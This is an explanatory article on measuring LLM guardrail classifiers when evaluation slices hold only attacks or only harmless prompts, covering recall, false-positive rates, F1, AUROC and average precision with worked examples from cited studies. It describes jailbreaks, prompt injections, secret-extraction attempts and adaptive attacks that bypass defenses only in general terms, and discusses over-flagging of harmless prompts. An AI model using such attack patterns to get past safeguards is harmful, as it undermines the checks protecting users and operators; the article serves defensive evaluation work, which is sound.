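# Reporting and aggregating safety metrics over single-class evaluation slices

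## What is a single-class slice, and why do guardrail tests contain so many?

A guardrail classifier is a model that labels text safe or unsafe. Developers place it alongside a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that runs a chatbot, to check a user's request before the LLM answers it or to check the answer before the user sees it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guardrail that reads the conversation and returns a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". The application then decides whether to block, refuse or rewrite. Because the guardrail is separate from the LLM, its owner can change what it flags without retraining the LLM. Other guardrails are general-purpose LLMs instructed to act as judges. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems of both kinds.

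A guardrail should catch several kinds of text. A harmful request is an undisguised request for something dangerous or illegal. A jailbreak disguises such a request, using methods such as role-play or code, to get it past the LLM's own refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override the LLM's existing instructions, often placed in an email or web page that the LLM is reading for someone. In classification, all of these belong to the positive class, so "positive" indicates a problem, as it usually does in a medical test.

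### From four counts to five metrics

Suppose a tester runs a guardrail on 1,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful and 800 harmless. The guardrail flags 180 of the harmful prompts and 40 of the harmless ones. A table of the four possible outcomes, known as a confusion matrix, holds the whole result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 200 |
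| Harmless | 40 (false positives, FP) | 760 (true negatives, TN) | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 200 = 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 40 / 800 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are in fact harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 220, or about 82%.
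- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 360 / 420, or about 0.86.
- The base rate is the share of all prompts that are harmful: 200 / 1,000 = 20%.

Recall is calculated entirely from the first row of the table and the FPR entirely from the second. Without the 800 harmless prompts, recall would still be 90%, but the FPR would be undefined. Precision is calculated within a column, so it mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones and depends on how many of each the tester included. F1 also depends on that mix because it uses precision, and it ignores the 760 true negatives, the largest number in the table.

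Most guardrails compute a score before giving a verdict. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, for example, converts its raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability that the text is unsafe, and flags the text when that probability passes a threshold of 0.5. The recall and FPR at a given threshold are the guardrail's operating point. With a higher threshold, it might flag 150 of the 200 harmful prompts and 8 of the 800 harmless ones, for a recall of 75% and an FPR of 1%. With a lower threshold, it might flag 194 and 160, for a recall of 97% and an FPR of 20%. Plotting recall against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under that curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. An LLM judge that answers only yes or no has a single operating point for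 each wording of its instruction, so it has no such curve.

### Three kinds of slice

Researchers usually test a guardrail on a dozen or more public datasets and report a result for each. A slice is any part of the evaluation that they report separately, such as one source dataset, one type of attack, or one language.

Suppose the 200 harmful prompts in the example came from a published list of attacks and the 800 harmless ones from an archive of office email. If a tester reports the two datasets separately, each is a single-class slice. The attack list is a *recall-only slice*. Every prompt in it is harmful, so the only mistake a guardrail can make is to miss one. The email archive is a *false-positive-only slice*, where the only possible mistake is a false alarm. A *mixed slice* contains both harmful and harmless examples, so a tester can fill in all four cells of the table.

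*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, reports accuracy for all its datasets in one column. A note explains that accuracy means recall on the purely malicious datasets and one minus the FPR on the purely benign ones. Without the note, a reader comparing the figures might not realize that they measure two different quantities.

### Where single-class datasets come from

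Most attack collections were originally built to test LLMs, and such tests don't need harmless prompts. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to compare methods of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They summarized the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies and used the summary to write 510 behaviors that an LLM should refuse to perform, 400 of them purely textual. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of test cases that get the LLM to carry out the harmful behavior. Harmless requests can't count toward this rate because they have no harmful behavior to elicit. AdvBench, an older list on which HarmBench is partly modeled, also contains only plainly harmful requests.

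Guardrail researchers then adopted these lists. Waibl and colleagues object that HarmBench and similar benchmarks measure whether a particular LLM complies with harmful requests, and that many of the attack prompts used with them were optimized against a specific LLM, so a guardrail's score partly reflects that LLM. The objection is strong for attack strings that an algorithm tuned to one target, but much weaker for HarmBench's plain behaviors, which people wrote by hand. In either case, the guardrail researcher gets a file of attacks with no benign prompts for comparison.

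Contests and attack algorithms also produce single-class datasets. Mosscap, a dataset from the security company Lakera, contains about 224,000 attempts to extract a secret password from an LLM, and LLMail comes from a Microsoft challenge whose entries were emails containing injected instructions. All the participants were attacking. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a paper on a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production, the attack-only sets are reproductions of published jailbreaks. One procedure rewrote harmful requests as 500 prompts in classical Chinese, and another rewrote them as 500 prompts in symbolic logic. The resulting prompts are all harmful because both procedures started from harmful requests.

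Harmless-only datasets have two separate origins. Some exist to catch excessive caution. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of benign prompts containing words typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore". A detector that reacts to such words rather than to intent will flag these prompts, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts every unsafe verdict on NotInject as a false positive. *OR-Bench* (2024) tests whether LLMs refuse too much, using a much larger set of 80,000 safe prompts. It generated harmful requests, rewrote each into five milder prompts, and had an automated moderator judge the results. Prompts judged safe went into the over-refusal set, and the rest went into a separate toxic set. Anyone who downloads only the over-refusal set has a slice where the only possible errors are false positives, even though a matching toxic set exists.

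The other harmless datasets are ordinary text collected for other purposes. Fomin uses 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, along with similar amounts of OpenOrca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions and questions (one Dolly prompt asks how hardwood differs from softwood). Such text is easy to get in large amounts. It is also much easier to classify correctly than NotInject, and a guardrail's false positive rate on one is a poor guide to its rate on the other.

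Some datasets contain both classes, but building them usually took extra work. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts for *XSTest* to measure exaggerated safety, the refusal of harmless questions because they sound dangerous. An LLM that complied with everything would get a perfect score on these prompts, so the team added 200 unsafe ones, most of them made by changing a few words of a safe prompt. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. Similarly, a guardrail that flags nothing would get a perfect score on safe prompts alone.

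Adding harmless examples to a dataset also requires deciding what counts as harmless, which the makers of an attack-only dataset can avoid. Waibl and colleagues started from 620 harmful and 100 benign requests and applied the same jailbreak techniques to both, so their test includes innocent questions phrased as attacks. They label these benign because they think a guardrail should classify requests by intent. The maker of a jailbreak-pattern detector could reply that the product is meant to flag those patterns. Both positions are defensible, and the detector's FPR depends heavily on which one the dataset's labels follow.

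### How common they are

Fomin's benchmark gives the clearest count. He compiled 18 datasets and merged two that share a format, which leaves 17. Adding up the sizes he lists gives the following:

| Kind of dataset | Datasets | Prompts | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious | 6 | 23,120 | 22% |
| All benign | 5 | 40,922 | 39% |
| Mixed | 6 | 40,992 | 39% |

Single-class datasets thus supply 61% of the 105,034 prompts, and some of the mixed datasets are nearly single-class too. BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, accounts for 15,000 of the mixed prompts and is 95.3% malicious, so it has only about 700 harmless examples. WildJailbreak is 90.5% malicious, with about 210 harmless examples. Only four datasets have an attack share between 30% and 50%, and together they make up 23% of the benchmark.

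Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guardrails on 19 benchmark groups, seven of which have no benign class. The number of attack-only datasets is higher than seven because a group can contain more than one dataset. Their prompt-injection group, for instance, consists of two language versions of the same 4,417 attacks. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, combined 16 public benchmarks in which the share of attacks ranges from 0% to 100%. Two contain only harmless prompts (NotInject, with 339, and a benign portion of the WildGuard dataset, with 971), and at least three, including AdvBench, contain only attacks. In the Sangfor paper, three of the nine sets contain only attacks.

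These four evaluations are not a survey of the field, and they are not independent. AdvBench, LLMail and BIPIA appear in both Fomin's collection and Goehausen and Sousa's, and HarmBench appears in three of the four. This overlap is part of the explanation, because anyone who assembles a guardrail test from public datasets will get a large proportion of single-class slices without having chosen them.

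A robust guardrail catches attacks, including disguised ones, without flagging so much ordinary traffic that nobody could use it. Recall measures how many attacks it catches, and the false positive rate measures how much ordinary traffic it flags. Oblakov and colleagues therefore warn that recall on their attack-only sets "should be read together with benign over-blocking". A mixed slice provides both rates from the same body of text, but a single-class slice provides only one, so the other has to come from different text that other people collected for another purpose.

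## What do recall-only and false-positive-only slices each show?

### Recall-only slices

The score on a recall-only slice estimates how often a guardrail, at one threshold, catches attacks like those in one collection. It can be a poor guide to another collection, even one with the same kind of attack. Fomin tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads an LLM's internal activations as the LLM processes a prompt. He trained it on all but one of the datasets in his benchmark, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B and a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. Both contain undisguised harmful requests, but some of HarmBench's come with a passage of context, which may explain part of the difference.

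Recall-only slices are good at exposing the kinds of attack a guardrail misses. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 attacks in which the injected instruction arrives in the output of a software tool. The Llama-based probe caught 98.9% of them, but when Fomin built the same kind of probe on a smaller LLM, Qwen-3.5-2B, it caught none. Ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, did not reveal this failure: the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.998. A recall of zero can be interpreted without harmless prompts, because the guardrail at that threshold offers no protection against that attack, whatever its false positive rate.

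High recall is harder to interpret. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub*, a 2026 developer guide from the software company Red Hat, includes a two-line program named "perfect_guardrail" that returns "BLOCK" for every prompt. The program scores 100% on any dataset made up entirely of attacks, but it would make the chatbot behind it useless because it would also block every legitimate prompt.

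Real products can come close to this. Fomin ran two small classifiers built to detect prompt injections, ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2, on his benchmark:

| Share of prompts flagged | ProtectAI v2 | Deepset v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Indirect injections (hidden in emails, documents or tool outputs) | 8.0% | over 99.9% |
| Attempts to extract a secret | 100.0% | 100.0% |
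| Benign prompts (FPR) | 4.2% | 82.4% |

Deepset has higher recall on three of the four kinds of attack and ties on the fourth, so someone choosing between the two from attack-only slices would pick it. But it also flagged more than four in five harmless prompts, which those slices don't measure.

A useful comparison is a rule that ignores the text and flags 82.4% of prompts at random. Its FPR would be 82.4%, and so would its recall on every attack slice. Deepset's recall on harmful requests is only 17.4 points above that. The same subtraction for ProtectAI gives 69.4 points on jailbreaks and 3.8 on indirect injections. On harmful requests it gives minus 4.2, because ProtectAI flags them less often than it flags harmless text. (The subtraction treats a point of recall and a point of FPR as equally important, which few deployments would.)

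ProtectAI's zero is partly due to its scope, because it detects injections and a plain request for something illegal contains no injected instruction. Scope doesn't explain why it misses 92% of indirect injections. A single recall figure for "attacks" would combine these two kinds of failure.

The tie on extraction attempts is less informative than it looks. The prompts in that category come from Mosscap and a small companion dataset, and Fomin put the same instructions before each one, giving the LLM a secret password and forbidding it to reveal the password. A detector that reacted to those instructions and ignored the user's message would also score 100%. To rule this out, a tester would need harmless questions after the same instructions, and the slice contains none.

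In another experiment, Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge and tried four wordings of its instructions. When told to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93.0% of indirect injections, compared with 46.0% under the next best wording. But with the analyst wording, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. If its recall on BIPIA's malicious emails was near its overall 93%, a flag on a BIPIA email was almost no evidence of an attack.

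### What a fixed list of attacks leaves out

If developers train a guardrail on a public attack list, or on very similar prompts, its recall on that list overstates how well it will catch attacks from elsewhere. When the training data included other Mosscap prompts, Fomin's probe caught 99.5% of Mosscap's test prompts. When he left Mosscap out of training, it caught 79.4% of a different sample of Mosscap prompts. Leaving out a whole category can lower recall more than leaving out one dataset. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of their harmful requests. When he left out the whole category of harmful requests, it caught 44.6%.

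The most serious omission is how attackers react to the guardrail. In a test, the prompts stay the same whatever the guardrail does. A real attacker whose prompt fails can reword it, translate it or spread it over several messages, and keep whatever gets through. Persistence alone helps, because if a guardrail catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts aren't independent. Ten trivial rewordings may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula suggests.

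Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks of this kind to bypass twelve recent defenses. He says that his own evaluation measures performance on unfamiliar but static datasets, and that a classifier that does well on them may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on guardrails for encrypted prompts, cites similar evidence about multi-turn attacks, which a list of single prompts does not contain. These attacks often get past even guardrails that examine the whole session, especially when the attacker adapts.

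Recall on a list of old jailbreaks may be a reasonable estimate of recall against people who paste old jailbreaks from the web, but it is closer to an upper bound than to an expected value when the attacker is determined.

### False-positive-only slices

A slice of harmless prompts has the opposite defect, since a guardrail that flags nothing gets a perfect score. Red Hat compared a guardrail made of text-matching patterns with a trained classifier on a roughly balanced set of attacks and harmless prompts. The classifier caught 82.3% of the attacks and the patterns caught only 16.5%. On the harmless prompts alone, the two look almost the same, because the classifier flagged 2.3% of them and the patterns flagged 3.3%.

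Ranking guardrails by false alarms alone can even put first the ones that score worst on mixed data. *Safety Reconstructed* compares 13 guardrails on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Two versions of Google's ShieldGemma rank first and second, flagging 2.0% and 2.5% of the prompts. The same two rank last on the paper's six mixed datasets, with average F1 scores of about 0.36 and 0.35, while every other guardrail scores at least 0.70. The paper uses a threshold of 0.5 for every model, and a lower one might suit ShieldGemma better. At 0.5, though, ShieldGemma makes few false alarms largely because it flags few prompts of any kind, including harmful ones.

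Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, found a similar pattern in a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. They report class-weighted F1, so a score of 1.000 on harmless prompts means no false alarms. Azure scored 1.000 on three of their five sets of harmless prompts, including PHTest. On their attack sets, it scored 0.010 on SAGE, 0.077 on a set of advanced jailbreaks and 0.162 on WildJailbreak. It scored 0.773 and 0.816 on the other two, so it was not equivalent to a rule that flags nothing. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing guardrail, but a modest bias in their choice of prompts could not explain such a large gap between the harmless and attack scores.

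In *HE-Guardrail*, Meta's guardrail, Llama Guard, flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two jailbreak detectors, GradSafe and JBShield, flagged three and one. The paper rightly attributes the lower numbers to "more permissive detection rules rather than uniformly better guardrails", since Llama Guard also rejected more of the attacks.

Like a recall of zero, a high false-positive rate is informative on its own. Granite Guardian 2B, one of the models in *Safety Reconstructed*, flagged 72% of the harmless prompts in PHTest. Even perfect recall would not make that rate tolerable in a general-purpose assistant whose users often write such prompts.

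### Harmless prompts are not one population

Even a bad score applies only to the kind of harmless text in the slice. Fomin's probe, with the same LLM and threshold throughout, gave these false positive rates on his five benign sources:

| Source | Kind of text | Prompts | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Everyday questions and instructions | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | Questions and instructions | 9,997 | 2.0% |
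| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 1,001 | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 9,924 | 7.6% |
| Enron | Office emails | 10,000 | 17.4% |
| All five | | 40,922 | 6.8% |

The false-positive rate on Enron is more than 40 times the rate on Dolly. Enron supplies 24% of the benign prompts but about 63% of the false positives. The overall rate of 6.8% isn't close to the rate on either dataset, and it would have been different if Fomin had included fewer Enron emails.

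The rate on Enron is probably high because most of the other email in the benchmark comes from LLMail and BIPIA, where nearly every message contains an injection. A probe trained without Enron could easily learn to treat email itself as a sign of an attack. In a separate experiment, where the training data included other Enron emails, the probe flagged only 0.8% of the Enron emails in the test set. Fomin doesn't test this explanation directly, but it fits his wider finding that classifiers learn to recognize datasets as well as attacks.

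Different guardrails also wrongly flag different harmless text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests defenses for a standard way of connecting LLMs to outside tools. On the same benign records, one configuration raised 92 false alarms and another raised 178, but only 35 records were flagged by both. A benign set that produces few false positives with one detector may therefore produce many with another.

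### Prompts written to look dangerous

Over-refusal sets, such as NotInject, OR-Bench and the safe half of XSTest, are designed to be harder than ordinary text. The *InjecGuard* researchers built NotInject by ranking words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then picking out words that ranked much higher among the attacks. An LLM and three people with security expertise removed words that had nothing to do with attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences, 113 with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them by hand.

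They tested each guardrail on NotInject, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks. Converted from accuracy to the share of prompts flagged, some of the results are:

| Guardrail | NotInject | Ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

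PromptGuard and Deepset flagged harmless sentences with trigger words more often than they flagged real attacks. This is strong evidence that they respond to the words, which neither of the other two columns would have shown. ProtectAI v2 has three correct false positive rates: 4.2% on Fomin's benign sources, 13.8% on the ordinary prompts here and 43.4% on NotInject.

The InjecGuard paper describes ProtectAI's 56.6% accuracy on NotInject as close to random guessing (50%). That baseline is right for a balanced set of two classes, but not for a harmless-only slice, where a rule that flags 1% of prompts at random is 99% accurate. The 43.4% false positive rate is bad because nearly half of these harmless prompts would be blocked.

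The false alarm rate can also fall on ordinary text while rising on alarming text, so a team that tracks only ordinary text can miss the increase. While developing their own guardrail, the InjecGuard researchers added training examples in unusual formats, such as tables and log files. False alarms on ordinary prompts fell from 21.5% to 18.6%, but on NotInject they rose from 24.8% to 35.7%.

An over-refusal set is difficult only for guardrails with the weakness it targets. Llama Guard 3, which detects harmful content rather than injections, raised fewer false alarms on NotInject than on ordinary prompts. Even on OR-Bench, whose prompts resemble harmful requests, Llama Guard flagged only 2.2% of 1,000 prompts in *HE-Guardrail*, not much more than the 1.4% it flagged of AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. *Safety Reconstructed* introduces LLaDA-Guard, which flagged nothing in NotInject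 but 12% of PHTest.

The mix of prompts in a set also affects the 'score. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts of each of ten types for XSTest, including innocent uses of violent words, questions about history and questions about the private details of fictional characters. When they tested LLMs in 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts (6.4%). Thirteen of the 16 were about fictional characters, such as a request for James Bond's social security number. The overall refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the decision to make such questions a tenth of the set. That share is reasonable for a diagnostic test, but such questions are unlikely to make up a tenth of what real users ask.

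### Why neither gives the false-alarm rate of real traffic

A deployed guardrail's false positive rate is an average over the harmless text it receives, with each kind of text weighted by how common it is:

FPR in traffic = (share of type 1 × FPR on type 1) + (share of type 2 × FPR on type 2) + …

If 90% of an application's harmless traffic resembled Dolly and 10% resembled Enron, Fomin's probe would flag about 2.1% of it. With an even split, it would flag 8.9%. A benchmark gives the false-positive rates for a few types of text, but only the application's owner can determine how much of the traffic each type makes up.

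Ordinary datasets fail as a substitute for a service's own traffic because their text comes from elsewhere. Twenty-year-old office emails and instructions written to train LLMs may not resemble a bank's customer messages at all. Over-refusal sets fail because their makers packed them with cases that are probably rare. Suppose 1% of a service's harmless prompts look like NotInject and the rest look like InjecGuard's ordinary prompts. ProtectAI would flag 14.1% of that traffic, compared with 13.8% if none of the prompts looked like NotInject. These hard cases barely change the total, but flagging them matters a great deal to the people who write them, such as a security engineer who asks about injections all day. The InjecGuard paper also warns that NotInject could understate the problem in specialized fields such as healthcare and finance, so the false-positive rate on NotInject isn't a reliable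 worst case either.

Recorded conversations are a better starting point, but they have problems too. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests detectors of risk that builds up over a conversation. The negative class in CoSafe, one of its datasets, contains many direct single-turn attacks. These count as negative only because no risk accumulates, so the paper warns against treating the flag rate on them as a false alarm rate. To estimate that rate, it uses about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. One detector flagged 11.6% of them when its threshold was set on one version of the paper's benchmark and 20.0% when it was set on another. Two other detectors flagged none.

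The researchers filtered even this sample of real use by removing conversations that contained known unsafe keywords. Some filter is necessary because raw chats include real misuse, and flagging it is not a false positive. But this filter also removes innocent conversations that contain those words, which are among the most likely to be flagged by mistake, so the false-positive rates on the remaining chats are probably too low.

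Unless someone filters the data or reads it carefully, harmful prompts stay in the "harmless" class and correct flags count as errors. In the study of the Model Context Protocol, one record labeled benign contained a request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, and the detector had correctly flagged it. This was one of two anomalies in a sample of eight, which the paper acknowledges is too small to estimate how common they are. Still, mislabeling matters most for the best guardrails. If 1% of a benign set is really harmful, a flawless guardrail will show an FPR of 1%, and one that misses those prompts will look better.

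### A benchmark with four slices

Some researchers build a benchmark from single-class slices on purpose and handle the consequences openly. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, wanted guardrails small enough to run on an ordinary processor. They used distillation, in which a large model (the teacher) labels prompts and smaller models (the students) learn to reproduce its labels. The main teacher was Llama Guard 3 8B, and the students learned to assign prompts to seven categories of harm. The test set has 6,361 prompts:

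| Slice | Purpose | Prompts | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Choosing between models | 1,585 | All harmful |
| Headline | Main reference score | 1,176 | All harmful |
| Stress | Adversarial wording | 3,000 | All harmful |
| Benign | False alarms | 600 | All harmless |

Only the 600 harmless prompts, 9% of the total, can measure false alarms. The researchers write that the other slices would report a false-positive rate (FPR) of zero by definition. The FPR of those slices is actually undefined because they contain no harmless prompts, and reporting it as zero would be misleading. The researchers set the 600 aside before training and weighted the selection toward harmless text that resembles a violation. The resulting rates therefore belong with those from over-refusal sets and don't predict the rate in ordinary traffic.

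The models rank differently on the benign slice. The simplest student, which counts words and short strings of letters and has no neural network, has the best score of any student on the headline slice. Its macro-F1 over the seven categories is 0.529, close to the main teacher's 0.556. But it also flags 25.2% of the harmless prompts, the most of any model tested. The student with the fewest false alarms, a small LLM, flags 3.8%, and the main teacher flags 4.8%. The difference between those two is 23 prompts against 29, which is too small to establish which is better, but the gap between 3.8% and 25.2% is large enough to show that the small LLM raises fewer false alarms than the simplest student.

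The researchers had written code to tune a separate threshold for each category, but they left it off and used 0.5 everywhere because the development slice has no harmless prompts. Suppose five harmful development prompts score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10, and five harmless prompts from later use score 0.55, 0.32, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02. The guardrail flags any score at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Recall on development prompts | FPR in later use |
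|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 60% |

Lowering a threshold can add flags but never remove them. On a slice where every prompt is harmful, each added flag catches a prompt that was previously missed, so recall can't fall. A program that maximizes recall will therefore accept any threshold low enough to catch the lowest-scoring attack. The last column shows the resulting false positives, which the program doesn't take into account.

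With seven categories, a low threshold is penalized somewhat, because a self-harm flag on a prompt about fraud counts as an error in the self-harm category. But the slice has no harmless prompts, so it can't show how often a low threshold would flag them. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues write that a fixed threshold "avoids buying recall with an unmeasured cost". The 0.5 they chose isn't necessarily a good threshold for any of the models, and they could have looked for a better one using a development set with both harmful and harmless prompts.

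Tuning on harmless prompts alone would push thresholds up until the guardrail flagged nothing. A change in training can have a similar effect. The team normally gave extra weight to the scarcer categories of harm during training. When they removed that weighting from one small student, its false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0%, which looks like a large improvement on the benign slice, but its recall also fell, from 48.7% to 26.0%. Both rates dropped to about 54% of their earlier values, the same result as discarding nearly half of the student's flags at random.

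## What happens to AUROC, F1 and average precision when one class is missing?

Recall uses only the harmful prompts and the FPR uses only the harmless ones, so each can be computed on a slice that contains only that class. AUROC, precision, F1 and average precision depend on both classes. When one class is missing, some of these metrics are undefined, while others still produce a normal-looking number that no longer means what readers expect.

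### AUROC as a count of pairs

Suppose a slice contains P harmful prompts and N harmless ones. Matching every harmful prompt with every harmless one makes P × N pairs. AUROC is then a simple ratio:

AUROC = (pairs where the harmful prompt scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (P × N)

Statisticians call the numerator the Mann–Whitney U statistic and use it to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, use the same kind of count to check their AUROC function. In the test file *test ranking*, they count how often positive examples rank above negative ones and compare the result with the function's output.

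The threshold example in the previous section had five harmful prompts, scoring 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10, and five harmless ones. The pairs work out as follows:

| Score of harmless prompt | Harmful prompts scoring higher |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.32 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.15 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.05 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.02 | 5 of 5 |
| All pairs | 21 of 25 |

The AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Without the harmless prompts, there are 5 × 0 = 0 pairs to compare, so the formula gives 0/0. The five harmful scores are compatible with any AUROC. If the missing harmless prompts all scored below 0.10, the AUROC would be 1, and if they all scored above 0.95, it would be 0.

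The ROC plot has the same problem. As the threshold drops from above the highest score, each harmful prompt it passes raises recall by 1/P and moves the curve up. Each harmless prompt it passes raises the FPR by 1/N and moves the curve right, which adds a strip of area beneath it. The strip's height is the recall at that point, which is the share of harmful prompts that score higher than that harmless one. In the example, the strips are 0.2 wide and 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1 high, so their total area is again 0.84. The points have no horizontal position on a recall-only slice, where the FPR is undefined, and no height on a false-positive-only slice, where recall is undefined, so neither slice has a curve to measure the area under.

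### What the other metrics become

In the table below, R stands for recall.

| Metric | Recall-only slice | False-positive-only slice |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the guardrail flags anything, otherwise undefined | 0 if the guardrail flags anything, otherwise undefined |
| F1 | 2R / (1 + R) | 0 if the guardrail flags anything, otherwise undefined |
| Accuracy | R | 1 − FPR |
| Average precision | 1 | Undefined |
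| AUROC | Undefined | Undefined |

Precision is 1 on a recall-only slice because false positives are impossible there, so even a guardrail that flags prompts at random has perfect precision. F1 then depends only on recall (R). With no false positives, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN), and dividing the numerator and denominator by the number of positives, TP + FN, gives 2R / (1 + R).

This F1 is higher than recall except when recall is 0 or 1:

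| Recall | F1 on a recall-only slice |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 |

The gap between F1 and recall is widest, at about 17 points, when recall is near 0.41. A guardrail that misses 40% of attacks has an F1 of 0.75, which a reader used to balanced datasets might consider respectable. When recall is close to 1, F1 falls short of 1 by only about half the share of attacks missed.

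On one slice, F1 ranks guardrails in the same order as recall, but averages over several slices can rank them differently. Suppose guardrail A catches 50% of the attacks in each of two slices, while guardrail B catches 95% in one and 10% in the other. B has the higher average recall (52.5% against 50%), but A has the higher average F1 (0.67 against 0.58). This happens because F1 exceeds recall by more when recall is middling than when it is close to 0% or 100%.

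### Recovering recall from a published F1

Reversing the formula gives R = F1 / (2 − F1). Goehausen and Sousa report an F1 of 94.3% for their detector, Gate, on a HarmBench slice of 317 prompts, and compare it with a published F1 of 98.9% for another guardrail, WildGuard. Fomin lists HarmBench as 100% malicious. If both slices contain only malicious prompts, Gate's recall is 0.943 / 1.057, or about 89.2%, which corresponds to 283 of the 317 prompts, and WildGuard's is about 97.8%. The 4.6-point gap in F1 then becomes an 8.6-point gap in recall, and Gate's miss rate is about five times WildGuard's.

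Gate's slice may not contain only attacks. Goehausen and Sousa write that they use F1 for balanced datasets and recall for all-attack ones, so their use of F1 here suggests that the slice includes harmless prompts. But they may have chosen F1 only because WildGuard's published result is an F1 score.

If the slice is mixed, the same calculation gives a lower bound on recall. The general formula is F1 = 2R / (1 + R + FP/P), where R is recall, FP is the number of false positives and P is the number of harmful prompts. False positives reduce F1, so a guardrail that produces them needs higher recall to reach the same F1. Gate's score therefore implies a recall of at least 89.2%. If half of the 317 prompts were harmless and Gate flagged 1% of the harmless ones, its recall would be 90.1%.

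### F1 averaged over classes

Some researchers calculate F1 twice, once with harmful as the positive class and once with harmless, and average the two scores. The result on a single-class slice depends on the kind of average.

A class-weighted average weights each class by its number of examples, so a missing class has no weight. On an all-attack slice, class-weighted F1 is therefore 2R / (1 + R) again. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Azure Content Safety's two best class-weighted F1 scores on attack sets were 0.773 and 0.816. If those sets contain no harmless prompts, Azure caught only about 63% and 69% of the attacks.

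Macro-F1, the unweighted average of F1 over classes, behaves much more strangely. The scikit-learn function *f1_score* includes every class that appears in either the true labels or the guardrail's verdicts. If a guardrail catches 99% of an all-attack slice, its few "safe" verdicts bring the harmless class into the average with an F1 of 0, and the macro-F1 is about 0.50. If it catches 100%, the harmless class doesn't appear and the macro-F1 doubles to 1.

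### Average precision

Average precision summarizes how precision changes as the threshold falls and recall rises. The formula in scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking* is:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth threshold, starting from the highest. In the ten-prompt example, each harmful prompt adds 0.2 to recall. Precision is 1 at the first three harmful prompts, 4/5 at the fourth and 5/8 at the fifth, so AP is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.625) = 0.885.

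Without the harmless prompts, precision is 1 at every threshold. The AP sum then equals the total rise in recall, from 0 to 1, so AP is 1 whatever the scores are. A guardrail that gave every attack a score of 0.01 would get the same result. The scikit-learn code issues no warning because every step of the calculation has a valid value. This makes AP more dangerous than AUROC on a recall-only slice, because a perfect score can go into a table without anyone noticing a problem.

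Slices that are nearly all attacks have the same defect in milder form. With random scores, precision and therefore AP stay near the base rate. On BIPIA, which is 95.3% malicious in Fomin's benchmark, random scores would get an AP of about 0.95.

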